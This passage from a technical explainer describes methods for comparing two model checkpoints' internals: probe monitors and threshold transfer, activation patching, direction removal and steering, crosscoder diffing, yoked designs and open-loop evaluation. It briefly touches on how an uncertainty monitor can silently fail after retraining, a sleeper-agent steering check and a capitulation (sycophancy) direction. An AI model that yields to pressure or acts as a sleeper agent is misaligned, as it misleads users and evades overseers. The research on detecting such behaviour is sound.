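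However, the corrected comparison missed a small real signal in all 20 trials in each of two settings. The repair agent's developers could measure both error rates on their own data. They could fit two probes to the same checkpoint on different samples of runs to see how much refitted scores differ when the model hasn't changed. They could also add a known signal to one set of activations to see how large a change must be for the comparison to detect it.

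### Thresholds and data splits

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a score, and thresholds transfer less well than AUROC. In the rotation example without noise, A's probe perfectly separates uncertain steps from the rest in both models, but an alarm threshold of 0.7 catches every uncertain step in A and none in B.

The same thing happened in milder form in Tsatsos's study. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them, even though their AUROC on OR-Bench had changed by no more than 0.042. Changing the dataset had an even larger effect. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

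The developers should therefore report B's alarm rate at the old threshold, which shows what would happen if nobody adjusted the monitor. They can then use separate runs to choose a new threshold, such as one that keeps the false alarm rate the same as before, and report how many uncertain steps the monitor catches at that threshold.

These results depend on how the researcher splits the data. As with resampling, the split should keep whole runs together, or whole tasks if there are several attempts at each. Otherwise a probe can score well by recognising the task, as happened with failure prediction. Allchin split the data by episode. Laubrock kept each human text together with the AI texts derived from it, and shuffled labels only within those groups.

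With replay, the training and test sets should also be split by captured input, so that both models' activations for an input are in the same set. These activations are often nearly identical. If A's is in the training set and B's is in the test set, A's probe has effectively been fitted to the test data, and transfer looks better than it is.

### Interpreting the transferred and refitted scores together

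The table compares how well the two probes separate the classes in B with how well A's probe separates them in A. It assumes that all the scores come from the same held-out inputs and that the controls showed no problems.

| A's probe on B | Probe refitted to B | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| As good as on A | As good as on A | The old probe still works on these inputs. B may still have changed in other directions, or use the information differently. |
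| As good as on A, but all scores are higher or lower | As good as on A | The threshold needs recalibration. The shift may be a real change in the property or a constant change in the activations. |
| Worse | As good as on A | The information is still there, but its direction or its strength relative to other variation has changed. Aligning the activations may show which. |
| Worse | Worse | The property is harder to decode linearly at this layer and position. It may still be present elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. |
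| Below chance | As good as on A | The old direction now has the opposite relation to the label. The old probe may have detected a related property instead of the intended one. |
| As good as on A | Better | B contains additional information in directions that A's probe does not use. |
| As good as on A | Worse | The refit probably failed, for example because it had too little data, since it could have chosen the old weights. |
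| At chance, as on A | At chance | The study found no linear signal in either model. Without a positive control, this is weak evidence that none exists. |

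## Interventions that test whether an internal difference affects behaviour

A difference between two checkpoints' activations can be large and reliable without affecting what either model does. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers use only the first to compute the probability that the model runs the tests next. On the same captured input, the activation is (1, 0) in checkpoint A and (1, 3) in checkpoint B. A probe on the second number always tells the checkpoints apart, yet both run the tests equally often. The 3 may be a by-product of training, or a later layer may cancel it.

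The repair agent's developers may therefore know that B has a higher uncertainty score without knowing whether this makes B act more cautiously. To find out, they have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Copying activations from one checkpoint into the other

Cross-model patching runs two models on the same input and replaces some of one model's activations with the other's. On a captured input *x*ₜ, it works like this:

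1. Run B on *x*ₜ and store its activations at the chosen place, such as the output of one layer or of one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions).
2. Run A on *x*ₜ, but replace its activations at that place with B's.
3. Let A's remaining layers finish the computation, and record a readout of behaviour, such as the probability of running the tests.
4. Compare the result with both unpatched models.

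If an output has probability 0.20 in A, 0.60 in B, and 0.50 in A after B's activations are copied into it, the patch transfers (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 75% of the difference. Copying A's activations into B shows how much of the difference a patch removes. The two shares can differ, for example when B holds the same information in two places. Copying one of them into A may be enough to change A's output, while overwriting one of them in B does nothing because the other remains.

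Patching a model with its own activations is a good identity test because it should change nothing. The researcher should also patch an equal number of random components from the same layers. If this changes the output just as much, the originally selected components aren't special.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to explain why training on arithmetic makes the language model Llama-7B better at keeping track of objects. Each text places objects in seven boxes, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that matched the full model's accuracy when the output of every other head was replaced with its average. The same 72 heads reached 73%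 and 72% in the fine-tuned versions, while random sets of the same size scored 0% to 1%.

A separate search in each fine-tuned model found a larger set of 175 heads, which largely included the original 72. The researchers then copied the outputs of some of these heads into Llama-7B. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and copying the heads that pass on the object's position also helped substantially. The random sets control for the choice of the 72 heads but not for the patching.

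Prakash and colleagues point out that the patch could have failed, since the models could have encoded the same information in different directions or at different scales. If it had failed, they couldn't have told whether the heads were unimportant or the activations were incompatible.

### States that neither model produces

Suppose each model stores its uncertainty in two numbers that are always equal. On some input, A has (−1, −1) and B has (1, 1). Patching only B's first number into A gives (1, −1), a combination that neither model produces on any input. A's later layers will still compute an output from it, but that output may not reflect how either model normally works.

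Patching both numbers avoids this combination, but A's later layers still receive a state from B's early layers that they were never trained to handle. The researcher can compare the distance between patched activations and their nearest ordinary ones with the usual distance between ordinary activations. Applying the patch at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength also helps, because an effect that grows steadily is easier to believe than one that appears only at full strength.

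### Patching while a model writes

Prakash and colleagues needed only one token per answer, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, patched models throughout long solutions to mathematics problems. They used Qwen3 models, which in thinking mode write out their reasoning before answering. In non-thinking mode, the chat template inserts an empty block in place of the reasoning. They trained the models in non-thinking mode with GRPO, an RL method that rewards each answer relative to others on the same problem. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 0.189 to 0.411.

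They suspected that RL had partly reactivated the thinking mode. To test this, they had the original model write responses to 128 training prompts, then ran it on each response twice, once after the prompt for each mode. At each layer, they took the mean difference between the two sets of activations and the seven directions along which the differences varied most. Together these span an eight-dimensional "think subspace". They chose this subspace without using the RL-trained model or the test problems.

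During the test, one model writes and the other processes the same tokens. At every position, and after every layer except the last, the writer's activation *h* becomes

*h* + *QQ*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*),

where *h*′ is the other model's activation and *Q* holds the eight directions as columns. Multiplying by *QQ*ᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies inside the subspace. This resembles a paired comparison in which the second checkpoint never acts, except that a small part of its activations now affects what the acting model writes.

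| Patched subspace | RL gain removed from the trained model | RL gain transferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Think subspace | 75% | 50% |
| Eight directions in which the original's activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |

Removing the internal difference from the trained model lowered its accuracy to 0.244 and shortened its responses from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Transferring the difference to the original model raised that model's accuracy to 0.300.

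Each condition has only 180 responses, two per problem. If we treat them as independent, the difference in accuracy between two conditions has a standard error of about 0.05. Zhu and colleagues chose before seeing any test results to compare removal with the think subspace against removal with the high-variance directions. That difference is 0.117, or 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that the removal effect is specific to the think subspace. For transfer, the think subspace exceeds the same control by only about 0.056, so specificity is much less certain.

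The random directions are a weak control, and the high-variance directions are a harder test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, eight random directions contain on average 0.2% of a vector's squared length, so patching them changes very little.

The original model scores 0.74 in thinking mode, so the transfer also doesn't mean that it lacked the ability to solve these problems. When the researchers multiplied RL's change to the weights by factors of up to 3, accuracy in non-thinking mode reached at most 0.72. Both results fit their view that RL mostly gave the model access to an ability it already had.

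Zhu and colleagues also patched single attention heads on fixed texts. Copying one head from the trained model into the original produced 44% of the activation shift towards thinking mode that RL had caused. The share was the same on 60 responses they had not used to find the head. This head is also among those that attend most strongly to the empty block. Because the experiment measured only activations, it doesn't show how much the head contributes to accuracy.

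### Joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other

A patch that replaces the whole activation at one layer, at every position, creates a hybrid model with one checkpoint's early layers and the other's late layers. Patching in both directions gives two hybrids, so a researcher can split a change in behaviour between early and late layers, much as the four-cell design splits it between models and inputs. Suppose the probability of running the tests is 0.20 in A, 0.60 in B, 0.45 with B's early and A's late layers, and 0.30 with A's early and B's late layers. Replacing A's early layers with B's therefore raises the probability by 0.25 when the late layers are A's and by 0.30 when they are B's.

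A hybrid made from two copies of one checkpoint should behave exactly like that checkpoint. The researcher should also try several joining layers and check that hybrids of the two different checkpoints still predict ordinary text well. If they don't, the two halves may be incompatible.

Researchers used a hybrid of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to test a feature from a difference dictionary that they had trained on *h*_B − *h*_A at layer 13 of 26. To find the features that matter in a given context, they calculated how quickly adding a little of each feature's direction moves the base model's prediction toward the chat model's, measured by KL divergence. One feature ranked near the top in several contexts where "concerns" was the token whose probability fell most from the base model to the chat model, so they suspected that this feature suppresses the word.

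The hybrid used the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's after that. The researchers gave it the start of a reply to a greeting, ending with an offer to help "with any questions". In 42% of 1,000 continuations, the next words were "or concerns". When they added the feature's direction at layer 13, this fell to 2%, and 40% continued with "you have".

With 1,000 continuations, the fall from 42% to 2% can't be sampling error, but all the continuations start from the same context. The researchers report no comparison with a random direction of the same size, which might also have disrupted a stock phrase. The replacements were fluent, which makes general damage to the model less likely. The researchers, who call their findings preliminary, also found a feature that made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer. The repair agent's developers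 could try something similar by adding their probe's direction to A and checking whether A then runs the tests more often.

### Removing a direction

To remove a direction *v* of length 1 from an activation *h*, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v·h*)*v*.

A later layer may restore a direction after it has been removed, so *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes the direction at three points in every layer. All runs use the same modified code and differ only in whether the removal is switched on, so any side effect of the code itself cancels out. As a negative control, the study also removes a direction that had failed its selection test. Removal can affect a model's first answer as well as its later response to pressure, so the study compares only questions that the model initially answers correctly both with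 and without removal.

A random direction is the more common control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses one for a behaviour it calls derailing. The researchers split their items in half, fitted a direction to each half and ran the experiment once with each direction. Removing the fitted direction reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23, even though it changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses.

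Removing two directions of equal length can take different amounts out of an activation, because the part along a random direction is usually very small, while the part along a fitted direction may be far larger. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the amount removed instead. For each control, the researchers add features in random order until their combined contribution to the activation is as long as that of the features under test, within a set tolerance.

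Removal can also lower a score by damaging the model in general. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) looks for features behind spatial reasoning in models that process images and text. Removing features that had changed when the model was adapted to images lowered a spatial-reasoning score by about 10 points, while removing random features from the same layers lowered it by 0.5%. Selecting features to remove without requiring that they had changed lowered the score even further, but it also lowered performance on general questions about images by 24% to 26%. This less selective method would have looked better if the researchers had tested only spatial reasoning.

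The second test must leave room for a decline, because a model that already scores at chance can't get much worse. This is one of the warnings in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which removes single attention heads from GPT-2 small. The researchers used one part of the data to choose the five of the model's 144 heads that mattered most for a copying task, then tested those heads on another part. Removing them had a larger effect than removing randomly drawn heads, including heads matched by layer, but the evidence that the effect was specific to copying was not robust.

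### Adding a direction

Adding a direction to a model's activations tests whether that direction can produce a behaviour, as in stage-wise diffing, where steering distinguished the real sleeper agent from the control model. The baseline is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. It is best to draw several, because a single one may happen to have an unusual effect.

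*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call tools, using a crosscoder with some features reserved for each model. When the researchers multiplied the contribution of one feature reserved for the RL model by 32, the share of responses that named a suitable tool rose by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82).

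Features reserved for the base model necessarily had no effect, because the crosscoder fixes their vectors for the RL model at zero. The researchers present this result only as a check on their code. They report no test with a random vector of the same size, which would be particularly useful here. Merely replacing the RL model's activations with a crosscoder's imperfect reconstruction raised its tool score from 19% to an average of 50%, and the score improved with all 48 crosscoders they trained. Many different disturbances might therefore make this model call tools more often.

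The 65 points are also the best result from many combinations of strength and number of features. Shportko and colleagues measured it on 40 prompts and acknowledge that they did not repeat it on new ones. Setting a feature to 32 times its normal strength may well produce a state the model never reaches on its own. The experiment makes it plausible that the feature can trigger tool calls, but testing whether the RL model depends on the feature would require removing it.

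### Reproducible features with no detectable effect

Fujisawa and Kondo ran a removal test with a matched control in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They trained crosscoders on activations from Qwen3-4B and a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics with GRPO and LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They used a score called ν to select features that appear to belong mainly to one of the two models.

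Two initial tests measured how many high-ν features the method finds when both sides receive activations from the same base model. In the first test, the activations were identical, and none of the 12 crosscoders produced a high-ν feature. In the second, each side received activations from a different half of the data. This produced 50 to 200 times as many high-ν features as the real comparison between the base and fine-tuned models.

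The second result occurs because a crosscoder uses one list of feature strengths to reconstruct both sides. If the two sides come from unrelated texts, a feature that helps to reconstruct one side is usually useless for the other, so its vector there shrinks towards zero. The feature then looks specific to one model even though both sides come from the same one. Training a crosscoder on A's activations from A's runs, paired with B's activations from B's runs, risks the same error.

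The features from the real pair and those from the disjoint halves both passed a check for reproducibility across random seeds, to a similar degree. Reproducibility therefore shows that something differs systematically between the two sides, but it can't show that a feature reflects a change in the model.

Fujisawa and Kondo then removed the high-ν features of the real pair and compared the effect with that of a random removal of matched magnitude, in a paired test with *n* = 100. They found no detectable effect specific to the selected features. They conclude that these features are consistent with a general drift between the models' activations. They also conclude that a high ν, even in features that are stable across seeds, is not enough to identify a mechanism behind the fine-tuned behaviour.

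### What a null result with 100 problems can exclude

Suppose the model answers each of 100 problems twice, once with the selected features removed and once with the random control, and each answer is marked right or wrong. Only problems where the two results differ provide evidence of an effect. If *q* is the share of such problems and *n* is the total number of problems (here 100), the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(*q*/*n*) when the true difference is small.

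| Problems with different outcomes | Standard error | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| 20% | 4.5 points | 13 points |
| 40% | 6.3 points | 18 points |

With 20% and an observed difference of zero, the 95% interval is about ±9 points, so the result would exclude a loss of 15 points but not one of 5. If fine-tuning had raised accuracy by only 8 points, the features could still account for the entire gain. Detecting an effect of 3 points would take about 1,740 problems.

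Even if a null result were very precise, other features might have replaced the ones the researchers removed, or the removed features might affect something other than accuracy, such as the length of the solution.

Zhu and colleagues found a large effect after similar training, also with GRPO and LoRA on mathematics. This may be because they looked for a different kind of direction. Their think subspace comes entirely from the original model, so RL may have changed how strongly the model uses it without creating anything new. A search for features that belong to only one checkpoint could easily miss such a change. The repair agent's developers should therefore also test directions that both checkpoints share, including the one their uncertainty probe uses.

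## Whether a model that only receives the inputs shows how it would act

An intervention on a captured input can show that an internal difference changes the next command. It can't show how the second checkpoint would do over a whole run, because in a replay the checkpoint's commands don't affect the inputs it receives later. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in *yoked* experiments, where one subject acts and a partner receives the same events but can't influence them. If the two later differ, experimenters attribute the difference to having control.

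### Kittens, monkeys and the choice of who acts

Held and Hein's 1963 experiment, which inspired tandem learning, used kittens raised in the dark. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes how pairs of kittens spent three hours a day for eight weeks in a lit carousel, where one kitten walked freely and its movements pulled the other along. Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow side and an apparent drop. Only the kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides.

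Other researchers found this result hard to replicate. One team suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings, so it gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to distinguish the drop without walking, while kittens that got similar light but had less to hold their attention did not. The toy-car group is better evidence that attention mattered, because the go-cart kittens had some control over their movement.

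Held's team also ran a version in which each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens later succeeded on the visual cliff with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. Differences between individual kittens can't explain this, though differences in attention still might.

The "executive monkey" experiment, which Joseph Brady published in 1958, had a more basic flaw, which was that he did not assign the monkeys' roles at random. In each pair, both monkeys received electric shocks unless one of them, the executive, kept pressing a lever. The executives developed ulcers and their partners stayed relatively healthy, which suggested that responsibility was harmful. But according to Gizmodo's *The problem with the famously godawful executive monkey*, Brady chose as executives the monkeys that quickly learned to press the lever, and these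 may have been more prone to ulcers from the start. In 1971, Jay Weiss assigned rats to the two roles at random and found, according to Biosource Software's summary, that control protected them against stress-related illness.

Developers who replay an agent's runs usually let the better checkpoint act, or the one already in service, rather than choosing at random. This matters less than it did in the monkey experiment, because developers can repeat their experiment with the other checkpoint acting.

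### How random variation becomes a systematic difference

Russell Church of Brown University concluded in a 1989 chapter, *The yoked control design*, that the design is seriously flawed as a test of whether control matters, and that no modification can repair it. Even with random assignment, random variation between subjects, within one subject over time, or in the effect of an event can produce a systematic difference between the two groups.

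To see how, suppose that each delivery of food makes an animal more active, and that having control makes no difference at all. Let *s* be an animal's sensitivity to each delivery and *n* the number of deliveries, so that its activity is *s·n*. An active animal earns more food, so *n* tends to be high when the acting animal's *s* is high. Its partner receives the same *n* but has an unrelated sensitivity *s*′ with the same average. The mean activity in the two groups is

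actors: E[*s·n*] = E[*s*] · E[*n*] + Cov(*s*,*n*)

partners: E[*s*′*·n*] = E[*s*] · E[*n*].

For example, suppose half the animals have a sensitivity of 1 and half have a sensitivity of 3. Insensitive actors earn 10 deliveries and sensitive ones earn 30. The actors' mean activity is (1 × 10 + 3 × 30)/2 = 50, while their partners' is 2 × 20 = 40, the mean sensitivity times the mean number of deliveries. An experimenter would conclude that control makes animals more active, and testing more pairs would only estimate the misleading difference of 10 more precisely. If the events are shocks that the actor can avoid, sensitive actors may receive fewer of them, and the difference can have the opposite sign.

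Some researchers try to equalise the subjects. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes an experiment in which some rats received shocks they could control, while their yoked partners received the same shocks without control. Before testing whether the rats could learn to control new shocks, the researchers adjusted the intensity until every rat responded equally strongly. The rats that had control earlier learned faster than untrained ones, and their yoked partners failed to learn. Adjusting the intensity makes unequal sensitivity during the test an unlikely explanation for this difference, but it can't undo any imbalance in the earlier training.

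Church's covariance can also arise with frozen models, whenever the acting model's readout is related to what it does next. Suppose the repair agent keeps inspecting a file until its uncertainty score is low. The acting checkpoint then scores low at the last inspection of each file, partly because of quirks in its weights. An equivalent checkpoint without those quirks will tend to score higher there. The same regression to the mean occurs when developers select steps by score, but here it is harder to notice because the agent's own behaviour selects the steps.

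Swapping which checkpoint acts reveals the problem. If whichever checkpoint acts averages 0.30 at these steps and the other averages 0.35, the internal part (B's score minus A's) is +0.05 on A's inputs and −0.05 on B's. The interaction is −0.10, and neither checkpoint scores systematically higher. Psychologists can't swap roles so cleanly because the first round changes the animal, whereas a checkpoint's weights stay the same.

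Other parts of the argument depend on changes in the subject over time, so they don't apply to a replay. The kittens' vision developed over weeks, and repeated shocks affected the monkeys' health, but recorded inputs affect a second checkpoint only through its context during that run. Church's point about variation within a subject also doesn't apply if the forward pass is deterministic. His verdict is therefore too harsh for frozen models, as long as each checkpoint gets a turn at acting.

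However, even without learning, a difficulty remains because the acting model's own actions often determine what information it receives. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes yoked trials of educational games in which one learner gets help tailored to their needs and a partner gets exactly the same help, which suits the partner only by coincidence. Similarly, the repair agent opens a configuration file that it needs, while the second checkpoint might have needed the test log. If the second checkpoint then has a higher uncertainty score, the reason may be that it lacks information it would have looked for if it had been acting.

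### People who watched replays of their own choices

A better control tests the same individual both when acting and when only receiving the inputs. *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience* (Appelhoff, Hertwig and Spitzer, 2022) did this with 40 people who had to decide which of two options paid more. Before each decision, they sampled possible payouts, which appeared as digits from 1 to 9. All participants chose which option to sample. Half also chose when to stop, up to 19 samples, while the other half always took 12.

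Every participant also made decisions while watching recorded samples they could not control. Half of each group watched their own earlier samples, with the original timing, and none reported noticing. The others first watched another participant's samples and then sampled for themselves.

| Group | Correct with control | Correct while watching |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the option and when to stop | 83.8% | 80.3% |
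| Chose the option only | 79.6% | 80.3% |

A choice counted as correct if the chosen option's samples had the higher average. Control over stopping improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, while control over the option alone had no detectable effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who watched their own samples and people who watched someone else's. The evidence is only moderately strong, with 20 people per group and a p-value of 0.03 for the difference between the groups.

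Recordings of electrical brain activity suggest that the benefit arises after early visual processing. Early visual responses to the digits were about the same with and without control. But later activity distinguished the digits' values more clearly when people could decide when to stop than during a replay, even in the first half of the samples. Appelhoff and colleagues suggest motivation as a possible reason.

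For a frozen model, this experiment would compare the model with itself on the same inputs, so the difference should be close to zero. A forward pass has no separate signal for whether the model is in control, and anything that could indicate this, such as a marker for the model's own turn, is part of the captured input. The human result is therefore no reason to expect a model to process inputs differently merely because software discards its output.

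The experiment is also a real example of selective stopping. People tended to stop after seeing large numbers, so the sequences they chose to end differed systematically from fixed-length ones. Appelhoff and colleagues therefore compared each group only with its own replays.

### Agents that learn from another agent's data

Unlike a frozen replay, tandem reinforcement learning trains the models. In the main experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues, two networks with different initial weights learned to play Atari games from the active agent's data, using the same batches in the same order. The passive agent played only in separate tests and did not train on the results.

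The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active ones. The same problem appeared in 57 Atari games and several other environments. After 100 million steps in the Atari games, the two agents preferred different actions in an average of more than 75% of the states in the training data. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent also strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and these errors grew as training continued.

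The *forked* variant removes the difference in initial weights. The researchers trained an agent, froze it and made a copy. The frozen original kept playing, and the copy continued to train on the resulting data. The copy therefore started with a good policy and learned from data which that policy had produced, but its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Performance fell more slowly when the copy trained on a fixed store of older data from many stages of training.

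Suppose that in some state the best action is worth 10 points and another is worth 6. The data contain the first action thousands of times and the second hardly ever, so the passive network might estimate their values at 10.1 and 12. Its average error on the data is tiny, but in a test it chooses the second action every time. An active agent that made the same mistake would try the second action, find it worth only 6, and correct the estimate.

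Ostrovski and colleagues tested several parts of this explanation:

- These agents normally learn partly from their own estimates of future rewards, which could amplify errors. When the passive agent used the active agent's estimates instead, it no longer overestimated values more than the active agent did, but most of the performance gap remained.
- When the active agent took more random actions, the data covered more alternatives and the passive agent did better relative to the active one.
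- When the two agents shared all layers except the last, and only that last linear layer learned passively, the passive agent performed as well as the active one.
- When the passive agent also collected some data, 10% to 20% of its own experience helped substantially and 50% closed the gap.

In another forked experiment, the copy was trained only to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its predictions became accurate, but its play still collapsed when it used them to choose actions. The researchers therefore attribute the collapse to a combination of data that rarely include other actions and a flexible network that extrapolates badly to those actions.

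Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found a similar problem with DreamerV3, an RL method that learns to predict how its environment responds and trains its policy on those predictions. They tested two passive learners on 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics. One was a tandem agent, and the other could use all of the active agent's data from the start. Both often did worse than the active agent, although having all the data sometimes made early progress faster.

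In a maze, only the active agent learned to reach the goal. Along its final path, the training data contained a median of 650 visits per cell, compared with 54.5 along the path of the passive agent with the complete data and 37 along the tandem agent's path. The passive learners moved into places that their data barely covered, where their predictions were poor. In some tasks, a passive learner did worse even when it had the active agent's predictive model at every stage of training, so errors in the policy contributed too.

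When 10% of the data came from the passive learner's own actions, its performance recovered in the tasks shown in detail. It did about as well when it collected new data only if its prediction errors in test runs were at least 1.35 times as large as on stored data. On average, 5.67% of its data then came from its own actions, not counting the regular test runs. Data from the later, more expert half of the active agent's training made the problem worse, because they covered fewer situations.

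These failures come from training on another agent's data, so they don't cast doubt on the readouts of a frozen second checkpoint. The experiments would be directly relevant if the repair agent's developers fine-tuned B on A's recorded runs. The finding that applies to a replay is that a network can make accurate predictions on recorded data and still do very badly when it acts.

### Why small errors grow over a run

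Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analysed this gap in 2011 for policies that learn to imitate an expert. Let *ε* be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at a step in a situation the expert has reached. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and a run has *T* steps. In the worst case, one mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar and every later step costs 1. With the same *ε* at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

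*ε* · [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = *ε* · *T*(*T* + 1)/2,

because a mistake at the first step can spoil *T* steps, one at the second step can spoil *T* − 1, and so on. The general bound, which allows the error rate to vary between steps, is *T*²*ε*. The cost can thus grow with the square of the run length, while the expected number of mistakes on the expert's own trajectory is only *Tε*.

Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the policy act during training. An expert provides the correct action for every situation the policy reaches, the researchers add these examples to the data, and the policy trains again. The error rate *ε* is then measured on situations the policy itself reaches, so the policy makes *Tε* mistakes on average in a run of *T* steps. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with an added loss of at most *u*, then by the performance difference lemma the total extra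 loss is at most *uTε*, which grows only in proportion to the run length.

For a policy that makes a mistake at 1% of steps, the expected numbers are:

| | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken steps on the expert's trajectory | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Lost steps when acting, if each mistake costs three steps | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Lost steps when acting, if it never recovers | 7.2 | 25.3 |

An open-loop test measures only the first row. A policy that usually recovers from errors and one that never does can have identical values in that row, and how much they differ when acting depends strongly on the length of the run. The repair agent loses one step if it mistypes a file name, but it may lose the rest of the run if it deletes the wrong directory.

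A replay of checkpoints also has no expert whose commands can be treated as correct. If B would issue a different command from A at 2% of A's steps, and both always choose their most probable command, B would follow A's 40-step trajectory to the end in only about 45% of runs. In the other runs, B would leave that trajectory, possibly with a better result. The disagreement rate shows how soon the two runs diverge, but not which one succeeds.

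In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues compared the prediction errors of driving models on recorded data (open-loop) with how well the models drove in a simulator (closed-loop). The two were not necessarily correlated, and models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Choosing the recorded data and the error measure more carefully improved the correlation.

One reason for such differences is that a recorded history can make the next action easy to predict. If a driver's action changes at only 5 of 100 steps, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 95% of the time in open loop. When it acts, the previous action is its own, so it keeps repeating whatever it did first. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues described a related failure they called the inertia problem. A stopped car usually stays stopped in the training data, so a driving policy may learn not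 to start again. The second checkpoint in a replay has a similar advantage, because its context includes A's earlier commands, which may help it predict what A does next.

### Validation error and success on a real robot

Failing to start moving was also the most common failure in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), which tested policies on a real, low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. Four kinds of policy trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm remotely. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from pretrained weights. A second version of Diffusion Policy trained on demonstrations that left out the idle moments before the arm first moved.

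Cowling ran 82 finished checkpoints on 25 demonstrations that none of them had trained on and measured their action error, the average difference between the joint positions a checkpoint commanded and those in the demonstration. Cowling then let the same checkpoints control the arm in 930 attempts. The table gives rank correlations between action error and success, where −1 means a lower error always goes with more success.

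| Policy | All checkpoints | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle moments removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full demonstrations | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The number of demonstrations could largely explain the correlations in the first column, which are strongest for ACT. More demonstrations both lower the action error and raise the success rate, and the second column shows that this alone would produce correlations of about the same size. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations in different training runs, none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero, so the action error was not a useful guide to which of these checkpoints would succeed more often.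 Part of the reason is that most checkpoints had only ten attempts, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in each success rate.

Between policies, higher error tended to go with higher success. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between the two across the five rows was +0.90. Diffusion Policy with full demonstrations had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Cowling measured error over the number of steps each policy executes between observations, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. Diffusion Policy executed 24 steps and ACT executed 100.

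SmolVLA and π0.5 both use 50 steps, so they can be compared directly. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Almost all of this difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. When SmolVLA did move it, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 73% for π0.5.

Across all amounts of training data, the arm stayed at rest in 47% of SmolVLA's attempts and in 96% of Diffusion Policy's attempts with full demonstrations. ACT and π0.5 always moved the arm. The recorded test data can't contain this failure, because the person in the demonstrations always moved the arm eventually. A policy that stays still even scores well on the idle moments at the beginning, since staying still is the correct action there.

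In matched comparisons, removing the idle moments from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's successes from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. Its action error got slightly worse, but the two versions were tested on different frames, so their errors are not strictly comparable. SmolVLA provides a cleaner comparison. Four checkpoints trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, while their action errors differed by only about 1%.

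Among attempts in which SmolVLA moved the arm, the correlation between action error and success was −0.81. Cowling takes this as evidence that the error is informative once the arm has started moving. However, these attempts still come from checkpoints trained on different amounts of data, so the correlation may have the same explanation as the first column of the table.

For some policies, the usual validation loss was even less suitable than the action error. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA train by removing noise added to demonstrated actions, and their loss measures how well they do this at every noise level. On unseen demonstrations, this loss rose during training to between 2.0 and 5.3 times its initial value, while the error of the fully denoised actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every one of these runs after a tenth of the training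 schedule.

Cowling calls this a case study because it covers one task and one arm. The room was also darker during the attempts than in the demonstrations. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy with full demonstrations started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2 of 50, so the darker room caused some of its failures. The open-loop score is still a poor guide to how the policy acts, because testing on data recorded in the original light can't reveal the lighting problem either.

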